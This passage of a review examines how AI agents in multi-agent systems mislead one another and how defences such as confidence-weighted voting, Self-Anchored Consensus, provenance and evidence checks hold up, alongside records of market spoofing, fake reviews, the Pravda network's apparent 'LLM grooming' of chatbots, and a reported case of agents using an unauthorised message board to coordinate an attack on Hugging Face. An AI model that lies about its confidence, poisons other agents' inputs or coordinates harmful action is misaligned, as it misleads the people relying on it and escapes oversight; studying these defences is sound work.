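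The researchers measured confidence in two ways. In one version, the agents stated their own confidence. In the other, a small classifier used a model's hidden states (the numbers inside the model as it answers) to estimate whether the answer was right. The best classifiers were correct about 84 to 85% of the time on mathematics and 93 to 95% on safety questions. The table shows results with six "malicious" agents when every agent could receive messages from every other.

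| Task | Source of confidence | Average agent accuracy, before and after | Group decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Agent's own statement | 70.0% → 90.0% | 90% |
| Mathematics | Hidden states | 14.3% → 100% | 100% |
| Safety questions | Agent's own statement | 25.7% → 30.0% | 30% |
| Safety questions | Hidden states | 14.3% → 100% | 100% |

The six agents weren't malicious in the usual sense. They ran a weaker model than the seventh agent, but they answered as well as they could and were instructed to assess their confidence honestly. In the first row, the seven agents were right 70% of the time before they exchanged anything. Even if the stronger agent was always right, the other six must have been right about 65% of the time.

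The starting accuracy of 14.3% in the hidden-state tests is one in seven, which fits one agent that was always right and six that were always wrong. The method found the right agent every time, but a user who knew which model was stronger could have done equally well by asking only that model. Each test had only ten questions, which the researchers picked to separate the strong model from the weak one. A method that works on 74% of questions would get all ten right in about one test in 20.

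Hidden states are harder to use between agents run by different operators, because the receiver needs access to the inside of the sender's model. A dishonest sender could falsify these values too.

### Self-Anchored Consensus

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested confidence-weighted voting with an adversary that always claims a confidence of 1.0. They compared it with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, which adapts the W-MSR rule for numbers and ignores whatever confidence the sender claims. It has four steps:

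1. **Answer.** Every agent answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1.
2. **Score.** The agents exchange answers, and each agent scores the ones it receives. Its instructions tell it to solve the problem independently and then evaluate the proposed answer.
3. **Discard.** Of the answers that score below its own, the agent discards the *F* lowest. If there are fewer than *F*, it discards them all.
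4. **Refine.** The agent reads the remaining answers and their scores, then revises its own answer or keeps it.

The agents repeat the last three steps for a fixed number of rounds. With seven agents and six rounds, this takes 91 language-model calls per question, compared with seven if every agent answers alone.

Suppose *F* is 3 and an agent scores its own answer at 0.9. It receives six answers and scores them at 0.95, 0.92, 0.85, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. Four are below 0.9, so it discards the lowest three and keeps 0.95, 0.92 and 0.85. W-MSR discards extreme values at both ends, but this rule discards only answers that score below the agent's own, so the agent keeps a wrong answer if it finds that answer more convincing than its own.

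The method requires an (*F* + 1)-robust network, whereas W-MSR requires a (2*F* + 1)-robust one. In an (*F* + 1)-robust network, each agent has at least *F* + 1 neighbours, so at least one answer remains after it discards *F*, and the discarding can't split the network into isolated groups. Seven agents who all hear each other form a 4-robust network, which is just enough for *F* = 3. But the condition doesn't guarantee that any remaining answer is honest. If three of an agent's six neighbours are bad, the agent can discard all three honest answers if it gives them the lowest scores.

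In most experiments, four of the seven agents ran a strong model, two ran a weaker one and one was the adversary. The table shows results for networks in which every agent hears all the others. The middle columns give the average accuracy of all seven agents before and after the exchange.

| Questions | Strong model | Confidence-weighted voting | Self-Anchored Consensus | Strong agents under Self-Anchored Consensus |
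|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% | 83% → 82% |
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o-mini | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% | 81% → 78% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Qwen3-4B | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics contest) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 61.9% → 0% | 61.4% → 58.6% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 (mathematics contest), three adversaries | GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% | 100% → 93% |

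The averages include the adversary's wrong answers, so with one adversary they can't exceed about 86%. Among the six honest agents in the first row, accuracy fell from about 80% to 17% under confidence-weighted voting and stayed at about 81% under Self-Anchored Consensus.

The last column shows that, with the new method, the strong agents became more accurate only on MATH-500. In the other four tests their accuracy fell slightly or clearly, although the smallest of these differences could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol solved every problem alone but only 93% after six rounds with three adversaries. The method greatly limits the harm that bad agents do, but a strong agent would often have done at least as well alone, with far fewer calls.

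### How both results can be right

The two papers use "Byzantine" for different kinds of behaviour. The bad agents in the first paper make mistakes but try to report how sure they are. If the stronger model is more confident when the models disagree, its confidence is therefore useful evidence. The adversary in the second paper reports whatever confidence will help it win. A rule that lets one confident agent overrule six others helps when the six are mistaken, but a liar can exploit it to overrule six well-informed agents.

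Surviving six weak agents out of seven doesn't contradict the limit that Lamport and colleagues proved, because that limit covers agents that may do anything at all. The collapse under false confidence shows that a receiver shouldn't let other agents set the weight of their own reports, though confidence may still be useful among honest agents.

The second paper counts the two weaker honest agents as "faulty Byzantine", so most of its tests with *F* = 3 contain only one adversary. In a smaller test on 30 mathematics problems, Lee and colleagues used three adversaries and four strong agents. The majority of honest agents was right on 93% of the problems under Self-Anchored Consensus and on 60% under confidence-weighted voting.

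### Can the receiver recognise a good answer?

With Self-Anchored Consensus, the receiving agent relies on its own judgement rather than trusting the sender. The experiments made that judgement fairly easy, because the adversary replayed a weak model's answers to unrelated questions. A model that first solves the problem itself can probably reject most of these. A more capable adversary would send the mistake the receiver was most likely to make anyway. The results on Colombian law suggest that such mistakes are common. A model that picks a wrong option itself would presumably also score it highly when another agent sends it.

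The weaker honest agents provide a harder test of the assumption. In the test with 100 mathematics problems, each GPT-3.5-turbo agent heard from four GPT-4o-mini agents that were right about 80% of the time. After six rounds, the weaker agents' accuracy had risen only from 26% to 34%. On MATH-500, the weaker agents' accuracy rose from 42% to 55%, while their stronger neighbours were at about 70%. The weaker agents evidently failed to recognise or use many of the correct answers they received. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and stay wrong.

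The assumption is weakest when an answer depends on evidence that the receiver lacks. A model can check a mathematical answer by solving the problem again, but it can't check a witness's account that way. When the deceiver in the turnip story invents an extra move, the receiver can't detect an error in the claim, so a score would measure only how plausible it sounds. Self-Anchored Consensus is designed for tasks with objectively verifiable answers, which excludes most testimony.

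Scoring reports by plausibility can also remove the most valuable one. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) notes that when agents hold different evidence, an honest specialist can be an outlier because it saw what the others didn't. Similarly, among cars that learn together, the one that has driven on ice can be an outlier.

### Checking the message and its source

A receiver that can't judge a claim by its content can still check the message that carries it. A format check requires certain fields, such as the observer, place and time, and rejects a message that lacks one or has text where a number belongs. It doesn't detect a time that is correctly formatted but wrong.

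Signatures that authenticate the sender stop a stranger from posing as the agent's owner or as a known supplier. This removes some of the false authority behind prompt injections, though a known supplier can still sign a false message.

Provenance traces a report back to its original observer, and could have exposed the falsely dated reports in the deception experiments. If the observer had signed and timestamped the report, the other agents could have seen that it was written before the last move.

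Provenance also lets a receiver count sources instead of repetitions. Agents that copied the same website, like those with the false temperature, then share one vote.

This works only if the record of where information came from is kept as agents pass it on. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (2026), a review by Yang, Xu and colleagues of 197 works, points out that every exchange in a chain can be valid on its own while a translation or summary drops the information's origin, which a later decision needs. Systems that control the flow of information give their strongest guarantees when the relevant messages pass through a trusted monitor, and have more trouble with reworded claims and hidden channels.

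Different sources may also belong to one party, so a receiver that counts them still needs to check identities. If two agents use the same model to read separate documents, they may misread both in the same way. A careful receiver would need to know how many independent observations there were and how many different models interpreted them.

### Messages that arrive intact but incomplete

A correctly formatted message from an honest sender can still mislead if some of its content is missing. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in more than 29,000 runs of multi-agent systems and introduced a communication fault into most of them. The 100 tasks included online shopping, website administration and software repair. The faults imitated accidents, not an adversary's attempts to push the agents towards a particular conclusion.

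A failure was "silent" if the agents carried on without rejecting the message or stopping, and the task then failed. Of 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, but the share depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Message arrives without some required content | 76.2% |
| Message arrives with altered content | 26.3% |
| An old message arrives again | 10.0% |
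| A request for action never arrives | 2.3% |
| Evidence never arrives, or misses its deadline | 0% |

The first row is the closest to filtering, because part of the message is missing but the rest still reads normally and can be true. The next agent has something to work with and continues, whereas some agent is usually left waiting when a whole message fails to arrive.

In one run, the verifying agent accepted a message that had lost three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was correct, but the researchers counted the run as a failure because the evidence for it was missing. The failure figures therefore include some correct answers that lacked proper support.

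The researchers also compared two ways of passing information between agents. In the sequential arrangement, a worker sends its evidence to a verifier, which passes it to the agent that decides. The "flat" arrangement adds a direct route from the worker to the deciding agent. When there were faults, 53.0% of flat runs and 3.3% of sequential runs succeeded. In matched runs, switching from sequential to flat recovered 19 to 27% of failures, while changing the language model recovered at most 4.5%.

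The extra route did much less to reduce silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat ones. It made almost no difference when the fault occurred before the two routes divided, because both carried the same damaged information. For the same reason, it wouldn't help if the worker itself left something out.

Checking the evidence worked better against incomplete messages. In this defence, an agent compares a message with what the task requires and, if something is missing or inconsistent, collects the evidence again from the original source. On tasks from a copy of Reddit, this raised the success rate with incomplete messages from 44.4% to 77.8%, the same as without any fault.

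The evidence has to be collected again, because a second copy of a damaged message contains the same damage. Zhou and colleagues showed this by letting a fault reach more and more of the routes. Their protection combined the evidence check with measures against lost and duplicated requests. Each entry gives the number of successful runs out of 18, first without this protection and then with it.

| What the fault affects | Sequential | Flat |
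|---|---|---|
| The first delivery of evidence | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
| The first delivery and later attempts to recover it | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
| Every route the evidence can take | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

An accident may affect only one delivery, but an adversary that controls the whole channel can put the receiver in the situation described in the last row every time.

### The same defences against a selective messenger

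The turnip story can illustrate how each defence handles deliberate filtering. Suppose a messenger passes on the reports of Amelia, Ella and Mason but withholds those of Hannah and Lucas. The three remaining reports are true and trace the turnip from the pantry to the blue box and then to the green bottle, but Lucas later moved it back to the pantry. The outcomes in the table follow from how the defences work, not from an experiment.

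| Defence | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| Vote among several readers | They agree on the bottle, because they all read the same three reports |
| Stated confidence | It is probably high, because no report contradicts another |
| Receiver's own scoring | "Bottle" fits all the visible evidence and scores well |
| Format check | All three reports pass |
| Signatures | All three are valid, though the messenger can't cut a line from a signed report without breaking the signature |
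| Counting sources | The receiver finds three real witnesses, none of whom saw the last move |
| List of expected witnesses | Two are missing, so the receiver has a reason to answer "unknown" |
| Separate route to the witnesses | The receiver learns about the last move, unless the messenger controls that route too |

Only the last two defences address the omission directly, and both depend on something the messenger doesn't control. The evidence check in the communication study works for a similar reason, since its designers knew in advance what each task required. It would be weaker against a supplier who can choose which true items to put in the required fields. For example, a supplier with ten test results can send only the best three if the buyer's format requires three.

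### Five questions for a defence

Papers on these defences often describe what a method blocks but not the assumptions it depends on. Yang and colleagues propose five questions for comparing such claims. The next table applies these questions to two of the defences above.

| Question | Self-Anchored Consensus | Evidence check with fresh collection |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm, and which route to it, should the defence block? | Wrong answers that spread between neighbours | Decisions based on incomplete or altered messages |
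| What can it observe? | The answers an agent receives | The message and the task's list of required evidence |
| What can it change, and when? | It removes answers before the agent revises its own | It rejects a message before the decision and collects the evidence again |
| What must remain trustworthy? | The agent's own scoring, and all but *F* of its neighbours | The list, the original source and one route to it |
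| What can it repair after a failure? | The agent's answer, if a later round corrects it | Missing evidence, if the source still has it |

The fourth question matters particularly for limits such as *F*. Group membership was fixed in 42 of the 44 evaluation studies the review examined. In an open system, agents can join or create new agents during a task, so a claim about what share of bad agents the system can tolerate is incomplete without rules for which agents may join and which are counted.

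The review also covers whether a harmful effect depends on interaction between agents. A prompt injection that misleads an agent working alone may mislead it just as easily in a group. In other cases, interaction makes the harm more likely or spreads it further. Some harms occur only in combination, as when two messages are harmless separately but harmful together. Others, such as collusion in a vote, can't be defined for a single agent.

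To tell these cases apart, researchers have to repeat the test without the relevant interaction, or keep the group and change the relation being tested. Only six of the 21 studies whose attacks had a single-agent counterpart made that comparison, and 12 of the 36 that needed a comparison within the group included one. The tests of Self-Anchored Consensus largely meet this requirement, because they record how the honest agents answered before they heard from other agents. The fall from about 80% to 17% under confidence-weighted voting therefore came from the exchange.

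The review finds that researchers have evaluated recovery less directly than prevention and containment. The experiments in which a deceiver left the system showed that removing a bad agent doesn't undo its effects. Its claims may survive in documents, in other agents' memories, and in permissions those agents granted or new agents they created. Recovery means tracing all of these, correcting or revoking them, and then testing whether the system is sound again.

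That tracing is harder when an agent filters reports than when it fabricates them. A good provenance record can link a fabricated report to the conclusions that relied on it, but it can't do this for a withheld report, because no agent ever cited it. Once the withheld report is found, the agents have to work out which of their conclusions it would have changed.

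## Records from markets, review sites and deployed AI agents

In a laboratory test, researchers decide who lies and then measure the effects, whereas court documents, regulators' orders and audits of working systems exist because somebody noticed or suspected a lie. These records can show that real suppliers mislead real receivers, and sometimes what it cost, but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many cases went undetected. The known cases may also be atypical, for instance because the people behind them were careless or traded in very large amounts.

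This problem is worse for filtering, because a withheld report may have left no entry anywhere. An investigator who suspects a false order or review can look it up in a database, along with the account attached to it. Withholding is also often legal, so investigators have little reason to look for it.

### Sarao's false orders

Navinder Sarao was a trader in London who mainly traded the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of US shares. In the Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he admitted that between 2009 and 2014 he placed thousands of orders he intended to cancel, to give other traders a false impression of supply or demand. He made at least $12.87 million from trading against the people he misled.

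He also settled a civil case with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator for these contracts. The CFTC's *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) explains why his orders worked. Many traders and automated systems expect the price to fall when sell orders greatly outweigh buy orders. The exchange shows them the total volume waiting at each of the ten best prices on either side, but usually not the individual orders, so they couldn't tell that much of the apparent supply came from one person. In the proofs, knowing who supplied each input greatly limits the damage, but these receivers didn't have that information.

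The plea agreement gives the gains from three kinds of false order:

| Kind of false order | Number | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of sell orders a few price steps from the best ask | 19,888 | $9.67 million |
| Orders kept last in line at their price | 2,136 | $1.32 million |
| Orders of the maximum size at the best price | 802 | $1.88 million |

Sarao used the program behind the first row 3,653 times, for an average of about seven minutes each time. Its orders had an average face value of about $129 million. While it ran, the price fell by an average of more than one tick, the smallest possible price change. A tick is worth $12.50 per contract, so his average gain of about $2,650 per use equals one tick on roughly 210 contracts. His real trades earned at least 1.7 times as much per contract when he had false orders in the order book as when he had none.

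Some of the difference in these figures could reflect Sarao's timing, because he chose when to run the program and may have chosen moments when the price was already likely to fall. However, he admitted that in thousands of cases his orders led others to trade at prices, in quantities or at times they otherwise wouldn't have.

His emails showed that he meant to deceive other traders. The orders alone could hardly have shown this, since honest traders cancel most of their orders too. In 2009 he told a programmer that he wanted to "spoof" the market down, and he later complained that other traders kept accepting his false orders, which was costing him money. A spoofer who wrote nothing down would be harder to convict, and so, presumably, would the owner of a trading program that had learned to spoof by itself.

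Sarao pleaded guilty to two of the 22 counts against him, so no trial tested the evidence. The CFTC (2016) sought more than $38 million in monetary sanctions and a permanent trading ban. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) attributes the light sentence to his "extraordinary cooperation" in identifying other market cheats.

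### The dispute about the 2010 crash

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then recovered nearly all of them within fifteen minutes. According to his plea agreement, Sarao used his layering program about 14 times that day, and its orders made up over 20% of the sell side of the order book on average while it was on. These figures don't establish whether his orders helped to cause the crash.

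The first official explanation didn't depend on spoofing. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the two main US market regulators, describes how, in a nervous market, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program took account of trading volume but not price or time, and it sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes while the price collapsed. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used records that identify the account behind each trade and found that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit".

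Five years later, the CFTC (2015) named Sarao as another cause. It alleged that he had run his program continuously for more than two hours immediately before the sharpest fall, putting almost $200 million of downward pressure on the price. It linked his orders to the crash indirectly, alleging that they contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book, which in turn contributed to the conditions that led to the crash.

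Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested this account on the full order book, recorded to the millisecond. They confirmed that sell orders had piled up in the hour before the crash, but only at prices well away from the best ask, where Sarao's method would have placed them. On a sample of days, they found little or no relationship between such distant imbalances and later prices, and where there was one, the effect was minuscule. They concluded that Sarao's orders were "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash, and that he couldn't have foreseen it if they had.

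Aldrich and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can rerun that afternoon without Sarao, and that outsiders don't know how the trading programs active that day worked. If some of those programs were checking for imbalances deep in the order book, and other traders left the market as a result, the data wouldn't show it.

Their paper appeared ten months before Sarao settled and admitted every allegation in the CFTC's complaint, including the one about the crash. His admission is good evidence of what he did and intended, because he knew both, but he knew no better than anyone else what the market would have done without him. He also agreed never to deny the allegations in public, so his later silence isn't evidence about the crash either.

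The crash was also far larger than the average fall during Sarao's program, which was slightly more than one tick. Kirilenko and colleagues report that the E-mini fell by 5.1% in 13 minutes, which is more than 200 ticks. The average may understate the program's effect that day, because the market was unusually fragile. At the lowest point, traders' waiting buy orders came to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the volume at the start of the day. But nobody has shown that the crash depended on the false orders. If the regulators' first explanation is right, a genuine order caused most of the fall, and no check for false orders would have rejected it.

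### Eight years at JPMorgan

In September 2020 the bank JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay more than $920 million over spoofing in the markets for precious metals and US government debt. This was the largest penalty for spoofing at the time, according to Fortune (2020). Court filings cited by Fortune state that 15 of the bank's traders caused others to lose more than $300 million over eight years. The CFTC (2020) counted hundreds of thousands of false orders.

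As with Sarao, the evidence comes from a settlement. The Justice Department charged the bank with two counts of wire fraud but deferred prosecution for three years on conditions that included payment. The bank met the conditions, and the court dismissed the case in March 2024. JPMorgan admitted responsibility for its traders' actions, and its securities arm separately admitted the findings of the SEC (2020) about trading in government debt.

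Both schemes ran for years before they appeared in the public record. Sarao's had begun by January 2009, but British police did not arrest him until April 2015. A list of prosecutions up to a given date therefore mostly shows what traders were doing several years earlier, and it omits similar schemes still under way.

### Withholding that breaks no law

The dark pools in Manheim's filtering example are legal. A fund that wants to sell a large block of shares may use one because other traders would lower their bids if they saw the order coming. The fund tells nobody anything false, but the other traders then base their estimates on visible orders, which no longer represent all orders.

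Ordinary exchanges also withhold some of their order data. The E-mini's order book, for example, is limited to ten prices. This does less harm because traders know the rule and can allow for the missing orders, unlike a buyer who doesn't know how many tests a seller has run. But a trader who knows that dark pools exist still doesn't know the volume of orders waiting in them at a given moment.

True information can also mislead when it arrives late. Aldrich and colleagues found that during the 2010 crash, reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund were increasingly delayed. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports were labelled as delayed, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't trust the data, then returned when the labels showed which reports were old. Alternatively, the frantic trading itself may have caused the delays,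 and the timing of the recovery may have been a coincidence. Aldrich and colleagues call their observations preliminary and leave both explanations open.

### Fake reviews and hidden reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has rules against both fabricating and filtering reviews, but it treats the two differently. Its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) prohibits fake reviews directly. A business may not write, sell or knowingly buy a review by someone who doesn't exist or never used the product. It also may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, or let certain insiders post reviews without disclosing their connection to the business.

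The section on suppression is narrower. It prohibits a business from using groundless legal threats, intimidation and certain other pressure to prevent or remove a negative review. It also prohibits a business from stating or implying that its website shows all or most of the reviews it received when it has left some out because they were negative. A business that hides negative reviews but doesn't state or imply that it shows all or most of them doesn't break this part of the rule.

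In Milgrom's terms, the FTC has prohibited sellers from falsely saying "I have reported everything I know". This is a sensible target because a claim of completeness stops buyers from drawing their own conclusions about missing reviews. But the approach works only if buyers do draw those conclusions when a seller makes no such claim. The wording also leaves a gap, because a seller who hides 20 negative reviews and shows the other 80, as in the earlier example, could arguably still say truthfully that the page contains "most" reviews. The section also appears not to cover sellers who invite only satisfied customers to write reviews, since it concerns reviews that customers have already submitted.

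Review hijacking falls between fabricating reviews and filtering them. A seller moves genuine reviews from one product to another, so they appear to be about a product they weren't written for. The FTC proposed a section on this practice but left it out of the final rule. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule Announced*, hijacked reviews are not technically forbidden "for now".

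The same note gives the maximum penalty as $51,744 per violation. Suppressing reviews is probably harder to prove than fabricating them, even where the rule covers both, because the investigator needs the website's record of submissions or a complaint from the customer whose review is missing.

The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) shows the mildest form of enforcement. The letter gives a business five business days to name the person in charge of the relevant policies and describe how it will comply. A warning isn't a finding that the recipient broke the rule, and the number of letters sent would be a better measure of the FTC's activity than of how many reviews are fake or missing.

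### Chatbots and the Pravda network

Anyone who publishes a web page can supply text to a chatbot, through its training data or through the searches that many chatbots run before they answer. In early 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, argued that pro-Russian publishers were exploiting this. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the group's article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, named the practice "LLM grooming", meaning publishing material in bulk so that language models will absorb and repeat it.

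The Pravda network is a group of websites unrelated to the newspaper of that name. A report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, describes 150 domains aimed at 49 countries. The AI Incident Database, which holds a copy of the report, cites an American Sunlight Project estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network writes nothing original and republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. A receiving agent that counted each domain as a separate source could therefore conclude that many sources supported a claim when all of them had copied it from one.

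The evidence about the network's purpose is circumstantial. The Decoder cites traffic data that put one of the network's sites at fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which seems very few for a network that publishes so much, if it is meant for human readers. But publishing copied articles takes little effort, and the publishers could have other reasons to do it. The American Sunlight Project itself wrote only of a "potential" intent to influence chatbots.

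In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of their responses, according to Sadeghi, who co-wrote the audit.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* when they put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in Manchester and Bern. According to a summary by UTS (2025), an Australian university, 5% of the responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, so at least 3% referred to such a site without repeating disinformation. Alyukov and colleagues found little evidence of manipulation and attribute the references mainly to data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little.

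The two percentages measure different things. NewsGuard chose stories because the network had spread them, so its figure measures what happens when a user asks about the network's own material. Alyukov and colleagues chose narratives linked to the Kremlin more generally, and called their study small. NewsGuard also tested all four of their chatbots, but developers may have changed the chatbots between the two tests. Neither set of questions is a sample of what people ordinarily ask, so neither percentage is the share of everyday answers that contain disinformation.

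The two explanations can also both be true. If a chatbot reads the first ten search results, perhaps one comes from the network when the topic is a major battle that hundreds of newspapers have covered, but eight might when it is an invented story that no newspaper has denied. The corruption fraction that matters is the network's share of pages on that topic, which a publisher can raise most easily where others have written nothing. The 250 poisoned documents had a similar advantage in training data, because almost no other text contained their trigger. A data void explains where false pages will have an effect, but not whether someone put them there for that purpose. Lawfare distinguishes false stories that reach chatbots because they circulate widely from deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems.

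An audit of answers can't establish intent, but it could measure the network's effect if the auditors repeated each question with the network's pages removed from the search results. Any false answers that remained would have to come from other websites or from the model's training. Telling those two apart would require another test with search turned off.

### Agents and people on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is an online forum where AI agents post, comment and vote, while people are supposed only to watch. It seems well suited to studying how agents mislead each other outside the laboratory. *MoltNet* (2026) compared the activity of 148,000 agents during the forum's first month with human social behaviour and found both similarities and differences.

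That comparison treats the accounts as autonomous agents, which is doubtful. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that the platform reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, but early reporting suggested that it did little or nothing to check whether an agent or a person was operating an account. A news report cited in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) also describes an exposed database that let anyone take control of any agent on the site. The number of sign-ups is therefore a poor measure of the number of independent suppliers, and a person may have written a dramatic post attributed to an "agent".

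*The Moltbook Illusion* tries to separate human influence from behaviour that arises among the agents, and tracks an estimated rate of autonomous activity over time. If a human wrote a rumour, the agents did not spontaneously invent it, but their response to it can still show whether agents believe what they read on the forum.

But it is also unclear whether the accounts repeating a false claim are agents that were misled by it. If the same claim appears in 500 posts, the posts could come from agents that read it and believed it, from one person with many accounts, or from agents running the same model that would have written much the same thing without reading anyone else's posts. To tell these apart, researchers would need a record of what each account had read before it posted, and comparable agents that hadn't seen the claim. The false accusation on Microsoft's internal platform is better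 evidence on this point because the testers knew that the accounts were agents, though they also nudged some of the agents.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR, examines a more serious incident in which OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is evidence that agents can coordinate harmful action through messages, but not that some of them misled the others.

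### Comparison with the laboratory findings

The spoofing cases fit the simulated markets fairly well. False orders moved prices in the direction the model predicts. The simulations' assumption that a spoofer can avoid unwanted trades is also close to reality, since only 90 of Sarao's 19,888 layered orders traded even in part. In the simulations, spoofing was less profitable when the false orders stood further from the best price. Sarao's records fit this pattern if we account for the time involved. He gained about $2,350 from each maximum-size order at the best price, and he cancelled most of these orders within two seconds. He gained only slightly more from each seven-minute use of the layering program.

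The simulations also predicted that many traders would keep learning from the order book despite a spoofer, because doing so would still be profitable. The CFTC's account of the E-mini market describes many traders doing this in the years Sarao was active. This supports the prediction less than it seems to, because traders in the simulated equilibria had adapted to the spoofing, while real traders may not have known about it.

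The prediction that spoofing costs others many times what the spoofer gains remains untested. Sarao's case gives his gain but no total for other traders' losses, and Fortune's report on the JPMorgan court filings gives the losses without the gain.

These records contain almost nothing on filtering to compare with the proofs, which show that it can sometimes do nearly as much harm as fabrication. All the prosecutions here concern fabrication, but that would be the case even if filtering were more common, because filtering is often legal and hard to trace.
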